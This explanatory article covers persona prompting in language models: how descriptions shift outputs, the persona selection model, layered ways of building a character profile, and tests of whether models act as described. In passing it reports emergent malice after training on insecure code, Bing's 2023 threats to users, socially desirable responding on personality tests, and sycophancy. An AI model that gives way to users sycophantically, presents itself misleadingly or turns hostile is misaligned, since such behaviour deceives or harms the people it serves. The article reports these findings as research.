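# Building character traits into language models by prompting, and the risks of personas written by models

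## What is a persona prompt, and why does it change what a model writes?

A persona prompt is text in a language model's input that describes a character, called the persona, for the model to speak or act as. It can be a single line, such as "You are a patient maths tutor", or several pages on the persona's temperament, values, habits and childhood.

Persona prompts have three main uses. Companies use them to give assistants and companion apps a recognisable manner. Social scientists use them to simulate survey respondents. The researcher describes a thousand different people to a model and has it answer the same questions in the role of each one. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) is part of this work, as are studies that gave models whole life stories. And people who run agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps)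 often store a persona in a file such as SOUL.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session.

In all of these uses, the description affects answers on subjects it doesn't mention. Looking at what a language model computes helps explain why.

### Predicting the next word

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of the next token given all the tokens so far. To produce text, a program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. The model processes a persona prompt like any other part of the text, so the probability of each new token depends on the persona description too.

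The probabilities come from pre-training, in which developers adjust the network's internal numbers, its weights, until it predicts a vast collection of human writing well. Much of that writing is people saying things, and it is hard to predict what someone will say without some grasp of who they are. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a short story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it too. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and what Linda does not know.

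Suppose someone asks a language model, "My brother wants to borrow £2,000. Should I lend it to him?" If the text above the question introduces the person answering as Marion, a careful, dry retired bank manager, a likely answer is "Only if you can afford never to see it again, and put the terms in writing." If it instead introduces Theo, a warm, impulsive youth worker, a likely answer is "He's your brother. If you've got it, help him out." Neither description mentions loans or brothers, but in human writing, careful retired bank managers and impulsive youth workers tend to give different advice about money, and a good predictor of human writing will reproduce that difference.

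One can put rough numbers on this, also invented. Suppose that two sorts of speaker fit the text so far, a cautious one and a generous one, and that they are equally likely. The cautious speaker advises against the loan 70% of the time and the generous one 10% of the time. The overall probability of advice against the loan is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40. Marion's description makes the cautious speaker much more likely, say 0.95, and the sum becomes 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.67. In general, where c stands for a possible character,

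P(next word | text) = Σ P(c | text) × P(next word | c, text),

with the sum running over all the characters that the text allows. The description does its work through the term P(c | text). This is a way of thinking about the model's output and does not establish that the network performs any such sum. Shanahan and colleagues, who also speak of a distribution over characters, explicitly decline to claim that the characters exist as separate items inside the model.

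A persona description can change much more than the advice a model gives. According to *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024), a role prompt can select, among other things, styles of thinking and writing, the speaker's circumstances and the language of the reply. It can also change what the model states as fact. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) point out in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that a model playing Darwin in 1882 denies all knowledge of DNA, though the same model can explain DNA well when it is not playing Darwin.

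### Base models, chat models and the system prompt

A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model. It continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer, or with more questions if the text looks like an exam. Developers found early on that they could make a base model act as a rudimentary assistant by formatting the input as a dialogue. Marks and colleagues cite a 2021 example in which researchers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request.

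Companies now also fine-tune the model, which means training it further in a way that changes its weights. They train it on dialogues and reinforce the replies they want from the assistant. This whole stage is called post-training, and it produces a chat model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. A chat model's default assistant persona is the helpful character it shows when nobody has assigned it another.

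A model trained as an assistant can still continue text the way its base model would. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a user's turn, the model produced the metadata of a programmer's notebook file instead of a poem, apparently because the sentence looked like a field in such a file.

Developers and operators usually put the persona prompt in the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, which the user may not see. A user can also type a description into the chat. Neither method changes the model's weights, and the character disappears when the text is removed. Fine-tuning for personality, which RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* treats as a separate craft, affects every later conversation. A persona prompt given to a chat model therefore acts on a network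 that already tends strongly towards one character.

The conversation that follows the prompt also affects what the model writes. Shanahan and colleagues observe that the opening description is necessarily brief and that the conversation extends or overwrites it, so a user can lead the model into a different role without meaning to. Their example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in February 2023 threatened some users and declared its love to others. Rejected lovers and machines that turn on people are common characters in fiction, and when a conversation starts to resemble such a story, the model becomes more likely to continue it.

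### Traits, dispositions and questionnaires

Here, a trait is a characteristic named in a description, such as "agreeable" or "cautious". A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way, judged by what the model does. A prompt can name a trait without producing the matching disposition. For example, it may contain the word "honest" while the model playing the character tells comforting lies. A psychological profile is a fuller description of a character's traits, values, motives and history, used as a persona prompt.

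For naming traits, most researchers borrow the Big Five, the standard description of personality in psychology. It places a person on five scales:

- openness: curiosity, imagination and a taste for the new
- conscientiousness: order, reliability and self-discipline
- extraversion: sociability, energy and assertiveness
- agreeableness: warmth, trust and a readiness to cooperate
- neuroticism: proneness to worry, anger and low mood

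Psychologists arrived at these scales by looking for traits that go together. People who rate themselves as talkative also tend to rate themselves as outgoing and energetic, so one scale can cover all three. People's writing is full of these patterns, so a single trait word in a prompt may well lead a model trained on that writing to express related traits too.

A personality questionnaire measures traits with short statements. The Big Five Inventory, a common one, has 44. The respondent rates each statement from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Agreeing with some statements indicates less of the trait, so the scorer subtracts those ratings from 6 before averaging the ratings for each trait. Suppose someone rates four invented statements about extraversion: "I talk a lot at parties" (4), "I keep quiet around strangers" (2, reversed to 4), "I like being the centre of attention"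 (3) and "I would rather spend the evening alone" (1, reversed to 5). Their average is 4.0, which indicates a fairly extraverted person.

Researchers can give the same statements to a model that is playing a character and score its replies in the same way. The scores show how the model describes the character, but a questionnaire cannot show whether the model behaves that way when it is doing another task.

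### Role-play and the persona selection model

The account that Shanahan and colleagues gave in 2023 is still the usual starting point for explaining this. They proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a role, which lets people describe the character with ordinary words such as "wants" and "believes" without applying them to the network. A model is closer to an improviser than to an actor who has studied the part in advance, and at any moment many versions of the character are still possible.

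In a game of twenty questions, a human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot usually hasn't chosen one, even when it says it has. It gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. A persona prompt likewise leaves parts of a character undecided. The loan example did not say whether Marion likes dogs, so two runs of the same conversation could give different answers.

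Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models. In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, extended the idea to chat models under the name of the persona selection model, which they don't claim is original. On this view, a network learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The user of a chat model is then mostly dealing with the Assistant, whose traits explain most of what the system does. Developers also need no special effort to produce human-like behaviour, which "appears to be the default", according to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary for general readers.

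The best evidence comes from cases where training a model on one narrow task changed much of its other behavior. Researchers trained models to slip security holes into code, and the models began to express a wish to harm people. Others trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer as though it lived in the nineteenth century, saying, for instance, that the United States had 38 states. Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of character would write the training examples. A person who sabotages code without being asked is probably malicious in other ways too. When researchers changed the training prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, the broad malice did not appear. This fits the explanation well, because writing insecure code on request is not a sign of malice. Studies have also found directions in models' internal activity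 that correspond to character traits, and both training and system prompts shift a model along them.

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *The Persona Selection Model* doubted that the code result supports the theory. The commenter argued that most people who write insecure code are just careless, so the theory's supporters could also have claimed success if the models had stayed benign. The reply was that the training examples looked deliberate rather than careless, and that the bird names could hardly have pointed to the present day. The commenter admitted that the bird result was harder to dismiss, but the general complaint is fair. The theory has mostly explained results after they came in, and correct predictions made beforehand would be much stronger evidence.

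Another objection concerns what post-training does to the network. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, a 2023 post co-written by the researcher Jan Kulveit, argued that what language models write enters the world of text they read from, so they do not merely simulate text from the outside. The pseudonymous writer Janus, whose 2022 essay "Simulators" had popularised the language of simulation, replied that the post had identified most of the key differences.

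Kulveit (2026), in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, argues that the Assistant is not just one role among many, comparable to John F. Kennedy. A model playing Kennedy cannot telephone Jacqueline or sign a cheque, and it knows nearly every programming language, which Kennedy did not. A model playing an AI assistant avoids these mismatches because there really are users, files and code interpreters, and they respond as the role implies they should. Much of modern post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model acts, sees results and gets rewards for success. Kulveit expects this to push a model towards an accurate picture of itself, and doubts that a model told it was Kennedy and then trained on a large number of coding tasks would end up believing it was a president in the 1960s. This is a prediction, since nobody has reported trying it. *The Bleeding Mind* says that the simulation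 picture has held up surprisingly well, but argues that it does not capture how a model's personas bleed into one another and into their surroundings.

Marks and colleagues concede much of this. They are unsure how complete their account is, and they report a result that a pure simulator should not produce. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message about a coin toss that would decide its next task. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which the model tends to prefer, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message, so it was writing as the user and not as the Assistant. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model behind it typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds. The Assistant's preferences had somehow affected text written in the user's voice. Marks and colleagues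 also accept that much more post-training could make models less persona-like. They had not noticed this happening during 2025, but they offer that only as an impression.

Dung and Thormann (2026) complain that researchers use the language of role-play in different and potentially contradictory ways, which probably explains some of the disagreement over whether a model "plays" or "is" its Assistant. For persona prompts, the dispute is narrower than it looks. Kulveit agrees that parts of the Assistant's character are arbitrary, and that developers can specify whatever they like in some respects, though not in many others. Nothing in a model's situation contradicts a prompt that makes it dry or impulsive, but its situation does contradict a prompt that gives it a body and a wife, at least once the model can use tools and see the results.

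### Who writes the persona

When people wrote every persona prompt by hand, it was easy to tell where a trait came from, because someone had typed it. But models have been writing personas for some years. *Character-LLM* (2023) describes earlier research in which a prompted model generated short descriptions of people and their behaviour, which the researchers then used to simulate social life with language models. When a model writes a persona, the writer model produces the description, and the performing model reads it and acts as the character. The two may be the same model, as when a user asks a chatbot to invent a character and then play it.

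A model-written persona is one that a model wrote wholly or in part. Partly model-written personas are common, since people often write a line or two and leave a model to fill in the rest. Some agents can also edit the file that holds their own persona, so the text they read later includes changes they made themselves.

In another invented case, a bookshop owner asks a model for "a friendly assistant for our website" and receives two pages about a character called Nell. Nell is friendly, but she is also self-deprecating, hates confrontation and lost her father young. The owner skims the pages, likes them and pastes them into a system prompt. The performing model receives all of it as one text, with nothing to show that the owner asked only for friendliness.

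People don't always think carefully about the traits they give a model. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who wrote the 2025 essay *the void*, believes that people directly chose most of the salient qualities of today's assistants, "perhaps thoughtlessly". It is not clear that anyone chose Nell's traits. The shop's owner never asked for her dislike of confrontation, but it could affect how the assistant handles a customer who is wrong about a refund. It is therefore worth asking who chose each trait in a persona.

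## How is a character's psychological profile built up in layers?

Layered prompting builds a psychological profile in steps, each expanding on the last. A person first names a few traits. Later steps turn those traits into habits, opinions, memories and goals, and a model usually writes a larger share of the text as the profile grows. There is no standard procedure, and people who build personas combine the layers freely. Researchers developed most of the layers separately, some to control a model's personality and others to imitate survey respondents.

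Suppose a software team wants a model to check its programmers' work and asks for "a code reviewer who is blunt but careful". Every layer below uses this example, and each new sentence about the reviewer is labeled in one of three ways. A sentence is *requested* if it repeats the request, *implied* if anyone who asked for a blunt, careful reviewer would expect it, and *added* if its opposite would have fit the request equally well.

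### Graded adjectives and numbers

The simplest profile is a list of adjectives with a degree attached to each. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues developed a systematic version in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023; peer-reviewed version published as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* in Nature Machine Intelligence, 2025). They started from the lexical hypothesis, the idea that languages have words for the personality differences that matter most to people. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg had used it to compile 70 adjectives in opposite pairs, such as "silent" and "talkative", which mark the low and high ends of the Big Five scales. A specialist in psychological testing filled the gaps, bringing the list to 104.

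Each pair gives nine levels. For "silent" and "talkative" they run:

1. extremely silent
2. very silent
3. silent
4. a bit silent
5. neither silent nor talkative
6. a bit talkative
7. talkative
8. very talkative
9. extremely talkative

The prompt tells the model to "respond in a way that matches this description". The description starts with a few harmless biographical sentences, such as "I like to remodel homes", and then lists the adjectives for the chosen trait, all at the same intensity, as in "I'm a bit introverted, a bit unenergetic, a bit silent". People chose all the words and a program combines them, so no model writes any of the profile.

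To test the method, Serapio-García and colleagues combined five traits at nine levels each with 50 short biographies to make 2,250 prompts, and had models answer a 300-item personality questionnaire under each one. In 11 of the 12 models, scores followed the requested level closely, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.80 (1 would mean the scores always rose in the requested order). GPT-4o's median score for conscientiousness rose from 1.23 at the lowest level to 4.85 at the highest, on a scale from 1 to 5. Scores for the small Mistral 7B Instruct moved by less than one point on average.

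Control weakened when the prompt set all five traits to an extreme at once. The average distance between Flan-PaLM 540B's low and high scores fell from 3.67 points to 2.53, and for the much smaller Flan-PaLM 8B it fell from about 2 points to 0.62. A builder who sets all five traits may therefore get less of each, though these are only questionnaire scores. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) later studied how Big Five prompting affects a model's abilities and safety in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*.

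In this form the code reviewer takes three sentences:

- I review code. (*requested*)
- I'm very blunt. (*requested*)
- I'm very careful. (*requested*)

The team never said how blunt the reviewer should be, so even here somebody has made a choice. The choice of word list matters more. "Blunt" is not among the 104 adjectives, and a builder who works strictly through the Big Five would probably treat it as low agreeableness. The words for the low end of that scale include "unsympathetic" and "disagreeable", but also "dishonest" and "immoral". A blunt reviewer ought to be more honest than most, so translating the request into a standard trait could reverse part of its meaning.

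A different list of adjectives would produce a different reviewer. *LMLPA* (2024) uses five grades and 50 pairs of adjectives. Its words for low agreeableness include "rude" and "cold" but not "dishonest", and its words for high conscientiousness include "thorough" and "cautious", which suit the requested reviewer well. *SAC* (2025) criticizes the Big Five itself as too coarse and switches to the 16PF, an older personality questionnaire with sixteen traits. One of these runs from forthright to discreet, which is much closer to bluntness than agreeableness is.

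A builder can also replace the degrees with numbers. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (Cho and Cheong, 2025) describes the Big5-Scaler method, in which the prompt defines each trait, describes how it shows in behaviour, and gives it a value such as 20 out of 100. The short version describes only the five broad traits. Longer versions also describe some or all of their 30 facets, the narrower traits that make them up. Again, people write the text, and only the numbers change from one persona to the next.

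This makes a persona easy to adjust, but the numbers are less precise than they look. Cho and Cheong raised one trait from 0 to 90 in steps of ten while holding the others at 50. The correlations between the assigned number and the questionnaire score were mostly above 0.85, but some were far lower, such as −0.24 for openness on one questionnaire with Llama 3 8B and the short prompt. Even a high correlation only means that the score rises with the number, so a character assigned 80 may not score 80.

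A more direct test with 17 graduate students put each student's own five scores into a prompt and gave the resulting character the same questionnaire. The typical error was about 1.8 points, compared with about 2.0 for random scores. In a further test, the short description worked better than the longer ones for two of the three models. A scale of 0 to 10 also mostly worked better than finer scales, so setting the reviewer's conscientiousness to 87 instead of 85 probably achieves nothing.

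### Personality Prompting: from keywords to a portrait

An adjective leaves the performing model to work out what a careful person does. Personality Prompting, or P², has a model write this out beforehand. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*. For a single Big Five trait, it works like this:

1. A person writes a plain request, such as "You are an agreeable person."
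2. The builder expands the trait's name into keywords from psychological research. For agreeableness, psychologists use words such as "forgiving", "generous", "kind" and "sympathetic". If the builder wants a low level of the trait, a language model supplies the opposites.
3. The builder gives the keywords to the model that will play the character and asks it for a short description of someone like that. This portrait then goes in front of every question the model has to answer.

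The same model writes the persona and performs it, so its own idea of an agreeable person becomes part of its instructions. Jiang and colleagues expected several short sentences to work better than a single instruction. They took the idea from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

P² was tested on GPT-3.5 with 120 questionnaire items. Each row below shows the score for one trait when the prompt asked for a high level of it.

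| Trait | No persona | Plain request | P² portrait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.50 | 4.12 | 4.54 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.83 | 4.96 | 4.92 |
| Extraversion | 4.00 | 4.58 | 4.58 |
| Agreeableness | 3.58 | 4.46 | 5.00 |
| Neuroticism | 3.12 | 2.83 | 3.75 |

The portrait helped with openness, agreeableness and especially neuroticism, which the plain request actually lowered. It didn't help with conscientiousness, where the plain request already came close to the maximum.

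A second test gave similar results. Jiang and colleagues gave the model either P² or a prompt built from three automatically chosen words, and it wrote short essays about what it would do in everyday situations. People then judged whether the essays showed the intended trait. For low agreeableness, they recognised the trait 84% of the time with P² and 66% with the three words. For high conscientiousness, the figures were 73% and 70%. This suggests that a portrait would make the reviewer noticeably more disagreeable than a three-word prompt would, but hardly more careful.

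Some of the gain also depends on the model's exact wording. When GPT-4 paraphrased the portraits in five ways, the openness score fell from 4.54 to between 3.67 and 4.25, and the neuroticism score rose in all five versions.

Results conflict on Alpaca 7B, a small, weaker model from 2023. Jiang and colleagues found that P² raised all five traits. Cho and Cheong tested P² with a longer set of questions, and four of the five traits came out lower than with no persona. Their short numeric prompt beat P² on every trait. Neither result is strong evidence about current models, and I don't think they are a good basis for choosing between numbers and portraits.

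For the reviewer, the keywords might be "direct", "frank", "thorough" and "methodical", and a writer model might return this portrait:

- You say exactly what is wrong with a piece of code. (*implied*)
- You do not wrap criticism in praise. (*implied*)
- You read every line before you comment. (*implied*)
- You lose patience with people who repeat a mistake. (*added*)
- You trust your own judgement more than the team's. (*added*)

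The last two sentences sound natural because blunt people in fiction are often impatient and sure of themselves. But a patient reviewer who welcomes second opinions would have fitted the order too.

### Interviews

Five numbers capture little of a person, as Cho and Cheong's graduate students show, but a long interview captures much more. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, by Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024), an AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, asking about their lives and opinions and following up on their answers. The researchers then put each participant's whole transcript into a model's prompt and had the model answer survey questions as that person.

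People do not answer surveys in quite the same way twice, so Park and colleagues measured the model against the participants' consistency. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, the model matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Models that received only demographic details, or a short description the participant had written, scored roughly 15 points lower.

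In that study, a real person supplied the content of the profile. Nobody can interview an invented code reviewer, so a builder who wants a transcript has a model play the interviewee and make up every answer. Park and colleagues' result does not apply here, because their transcripts helped by supplying true information about a real person.

An invented interview can still be useful. It settles many of the questions that a short persona prompt leaves open, and gives the performing model examples of how the character talks. The reviewer's answers might include:

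- I run the tests myself, even if the author says they passed. (*implied*)
- If a change is broken, I say so in my first sentence. (*implied*)
- Years ago I approved a change that shut down a hospital's booking system for a day. (*added*)
- Since then I have assumed that authors hide their mistakes. (*added*)
- I would rather lose a friend than miss a bug. (*added*)

An interviewer's questions encourage the model to write this kind of material. When the interviewer asks about a formative mistake, the model has to invent one, and it tends to give the mistake consequences.

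### Life stories and attribute trees

A life story explains how the character became who they are. The best-known method is Anthology, which Suhong Moon and colleagues presented in 2024 in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*. They had base models answer an open question, such as "Tell me about yourself", with a first-person life story. They then had the models answer demographic questions as each narrator, and matched the stories to real survey respondents with similar demographics. To predict how a respondent would answer a new question, they put the matching story in the prompt.

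The stories brought the spread of answers up to 18% closer to that of real people in Pew Research Center surveys, and improved consistency measures by up to 27%, compared with other ways of describing respondents. A base model suits this work because it hasn't been trained to speak mainly as a helpful assistant.

In Anthology, Moon and colleagues generated many life stories first and then looked for the ones they needed. A builder could find a code reviewer this way, by generating a few thousand life stories and keeping those whose narrators seem blunt and careful. More often, people start with the traits in a profile and ask a model to write a childhood that explains them. Moon and colleagues' results are not evidence that this helps.

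DeepPersona, a system from 2025, replaces the free story with a tree of attributes extracted from thousands of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. Broad headings branch into narrower ones, so health might lead to diet and then to a particular food allergy. The program picks a few attributes at a time, and a model fills in each value based on those it has already written, until the persona has hundreds of them. The DeepPersona paper reports that these personas improved personalised question answering by 11.6% on average and narrowed the gap between simulated and real survey answers by 31.7%. The tree ensures that a profile covers subjects a storyteller would skip, but a model writes nearly all of the content.

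A model that has read the reviewer's interview might supply this history:

- You grew up in a fishing town, the eldest of four. (*added*)
- Your father repaired boat engines and checked every bolt twice. (*added*)
- He used to say that politeness had drowned more men than storms. (*added*)
- You left your first job after a manager overruled your warning. (*added*)
- You have avoided asking managers for help ever since. (*added*)

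The father and his saying explain why a child would be careful and blunt, but the request didn't ask for either. The sentence about managers could affect what the reviewer does if it ever finds a problem it should report.

### Character sheets

People who make characters for role-play often organise this material as a sheet with named fields. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) drew up a standard sheet in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, using psychological theory and 50 popular profiles that users had written for Risu AI, a role-play application. It has 28 fields under five headings: personal attributes, personality traits, interpersonal relationships, motivations and abilities.

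Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled in the sheet for 211 characters. For the 109 who came from well-known films, dramas and animations, it summarised fan-written web pages. The other 102 were new. For each new character, a program drew random values for eleven variables, covering demographics, a personality trait and a genre, and Claude rejected combinations that made no sense. Another model, GPT-oss-120B, then wrote a story about the character, which Claude summarised into the sheet.

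The finished sheets for the new characters contained about 135 separate facts on average, more than ten times the eleven starting values. Jun and colleagues checked the profiles against their source material and found support for 92% of the facts. That is a good result for the summaries, but the source material for a new character was a story made up by a model, so any invention already in the story would count as supported.

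Their main experiment tested which properties of a profile affect how well a model plays it. They compared famous characters with new ones, sheets with prose versions of the same content, and moral characters with immoral ones. Five open-weight models played the characters in two tests, and GPT-4o judged the results. PersonaGym uses single interview questions, scored from 1 to 5. CoSER uses scenes with several characters, and average scores ranged from about 19 to 45.

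| Comparison | Difference on PersonaGym | Difference on CoSER |
|---|---|---|
| Famous or new | 0.07 at most, in either direction | New characters 1.7 to 4.5 higher |
| Sheet or prose | 0.07 at most | 2.5 at most, in either direction |
| Moral or immoral | Immoral characters 0.20 to 0.35 lower | Immoral characters 5.9 to 9.2 lower |

Only the moral difference was statistically significant for every model in both tests. The advantage of new characters on CoSER was significant for just one of the five models. These results are mostly reassuring for an invented code reviewer, since a model can play an unfamiliar character about as well as a famous one. The layout of the profile also hardly affects the model's performance, though a sheet is probably easier for a person to check and edit.

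The result does not show that a full sheet works better than a short description, because all the profiles were long, at roughly 550 to 620 words, and the sheet and prose versions held the same facts. Jun and colleagues cite earlier work in which guidelines for behaviour produced better role-play than descriptive sketches. This gives some support for writing traits as behaviour, but not for adding a childhood history.

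The moral difference may be inflated in PersonaGym because one of its five criteria is the control of toxic language, so a model could lose points by playing a villain faithfully. But the difference also appeared in CoSER, which has no such criterion, and three human graders rated moral characters higher in both tests.

Jun and colleagues then rewrote moral characters as immoral ones and vice versa, keeping their personal details. With Qwen3-235B, making moral characters immoral cut the CoSER score by 22.2 points, while making immoral characters moral raised it by only 3.5. Before the rewriting, the scores of the two groups differed by 8.4 points. If that original comparison was fair, the 22.2-point drop is far too large to come from morality alone. Perhaps the rewritten immoral characters were more extreme than the original ones, or the parts of their profiles no longer fitted together.

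Training on human preferences between replies seems to contribute. The researchers compared an OLMo model before and after this training, and the gap on CoSER grew from 4.5 points to 7.6. Scores for fidelity to the profile rose slightly for moral characters, from 15.9 to 16.7, but fell by almost half for immoral ones, from 13.4 to 7.0. Of the parts of immoral characters' profiles, models handled personality traits such as extraversion well and did worst with goals and moral beliefs.

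To counter this, Jun and colleagues changed how the program picks each word. It runs the model twice, once with the full profile and once with a version that leaves out the immoral fields. If z is the score that the model gives to a possible next token, the program uses

z(new) = z(full) + α × (z(full) − z(cleaned)).

Setting α to 1, as in the experiments, doubles the effect of the missing fields. On Qwen3-8B, immoral characters' fidelity scores rose from 6.4 to 14.4, and the overall moral gap shrank from 6.0 points to 4.5. The method therefore makes a model follow the parts of a profile whose effect its training had weakened, regardless of who wrote them.

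The reviewer is not a villain, but its sheet has the same fields. An extract might read:

- Personal attributes: She is 52 and has worked in software for 25 years. (*added*)
- Personality traits: She is forthright and methodical. (*implied*)
- Interpersonal relationships: Her colleagues respect her, but none of them confides in her. (*added*)
- Motivations, goal: She wants no defect to reach a user. (*implied*)
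- Motivations, morality: She thinks that people who hide errors deserve public embarrassment. (*added*)
- Abilities: She is an expert in database security. (*added*)

### Counting the sentences

The reviewer's profile now has 24 sentences.

| Layer | Who writes it | Requested | Implied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded adjectives | A person, with a template | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Portrait | The writer model, from keywords | 0 | 3 | 2 |
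| Interview | The writer model, as the character | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Life story | The writer model | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Character sheet | The writer model, from the earlier layers | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | | 3 | 7 | 14 |

More than half of the sentences are additions. The example is invented, so this proportion isn't evidence of what real models add, which researchers have measured separately. Some of the marks are also debatable, since a reviewer who would rather lose a friend than miss a bug is arguably just careful.

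Counting sentences also weights them all equally. The fishing town will probably never affect a review, but the line about public embarrassment could affect many. That line grew out of earlier material in the profile. The interview called for a formative mistake, so the writer model invented the hospital failure. The failure gave the reviewer a reason to suspect authors of hiding their errors, and the sheet turned that suspicion into a moral belief. Each step follows reasonably from the one before, yet the team asked for a blunt and careful reviewer and got one that might humiliate a junior programmer. Deleting the line from the sheet would not fully solve the problem, because the performing model would still read the interview that led to it.

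## Does the model behave like the character described?

The invented code reviewer ended up believing that people who hide errors deserve public embarrassment. Whether that belief matters depends on how closely a model's behaviour follows its persona prompt. Researchers have tested this by having the model answer questionnaires as the character, giving the character tasks, checking whether it is still the same character many messages later, and comparing a large group of characters with a large group of real people. Models do very well on the questionnaires and much worse on the other three tests.

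### Answering questionnaires in character

Serapio-García and colleagues had already shown that most models can shift their questionnaire scores on request. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) introduced TRAIT, a set of 8,000 multiple-choice questions that are closer to everyday decisions. They took 71 statements from two human questionnaires, one on the Big Five and one on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, and had GPT-4 expand them into situations. In one, somebody who walks to clear their head has invited friends along, finds the walks less peaceful, and asks for advice. Two of the four answers suit a sociable adviser and the other two suit a solitary one.

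Lee and colleagues told each model that it was high or low in a trait and explained the trait. GPT-4 scored 95.2 out of 100 for choosing answers that matched the assigned level, and three weaker models scored between 73.3 and 88.3. Some characters were harder to produce. The average score was 91.1 for low psychopathy, but 79.8 for high psychopathy and 72.3 for high neuroticism. The psychopathy result fits Jun and colleagues' finding that models play immoral characters worse than moral ones.

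These scores slightly overstate how well the model behaves like the character described. GPT-4 wrote each answer to signal a high or low level of one trait, and the prompt named that trait. A model could score well just by recognising which answers match the trait's name.

Models also present themselves favourably when they can tell they are taking a personality test. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models 100 Big Five statements in batches, starting a new conversation for each batch. When GPT-4 saw 20 statements at a time instead of one, its scores on all five traits moved towards the end people find more attractive. The average shift was 1.2 standard deviations, which is large compared with how much people differ. Its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale.

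GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five statements more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey had about the same effect as showing it five statements. Negating all the statements cut the shift roughly in half, so a tendency to agree with every statement explains only part of the shift.

Salecha and colleagues assigned no personas, so their result concerns the default assistant persona. *Chatbots with personality?*, a November 2026 press release from Mainz University, describes a similar pattern in seven older models, which presented themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than 70 people did.

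Assigned characters can shift in the same way. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) gave 50 personas to nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. The models answered as each persona twice, once honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the instruction to impress shifted scores on all five traits in the flattering direction in every model. Okada and colleagues then paired statements that were about equally flattering and asked which described the character better. With this format, only 4 of the 45 combinations of model and trait shifted significantly.

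This shows that a rating scale offers little protection if models try to look good. The models were told to do so, and the result does not show that they would do it unprompted. The paired format recovered the assigned personalities somewhat less accurately than the rating scale, perhaps partly because it collected half as many answers.

### Acting in character

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared what 12 chat models said about themselves with what they did. They adapted tasks that psychologists use on people:

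- **Risk-taking.** The model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards earn points and bad ones lose them.
- **Social bias.** The model matches names associated with two social groups to good and bad words.
- **Honesty.** The model answers factual questions and states its confidence twice, so that the researchers can compare its confidence with its accuracy and with itself.
- **Sycophancy.** The model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion. The researchers record whether it gives way.

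Studies of people predict how each trait should relate to each task. For example, people with more self-control usually take fewer risks. In the models, only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the expected direction, about what chance would give.

Half of the 12 models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (weights), and the larger ones did somewhat better. Links ran in the expected direction 64% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for the largest Qwen model. Only the Qwen result was clearly better than chance.

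Han and colleagues then assigned the models personas. A persona prompt for agreeableness greatly raised the models' self-reported agreeableness but had a weak and inconsistent effect on sycophancy, measured by how often they gave way to the user. A prompt for self-control raised self-reported self-control but did not reliably change their behavior in the card game. The researchers also calculated how well each measure predicted whether a persona was present, with zero meaning no predictive value. Self-reported agreeableness scored between 3.6 and 4.4, depending on the style of prompt, and sycophancy scored between −0.05 and 0.32.

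These may be poor tests of the personas. An agreeable person won't necessarily change their mind about a moral dilemma because a stranger disagrees. Even in people, broad traits only weakly predict particular actions, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, so a model could play its character well and still show no effect.

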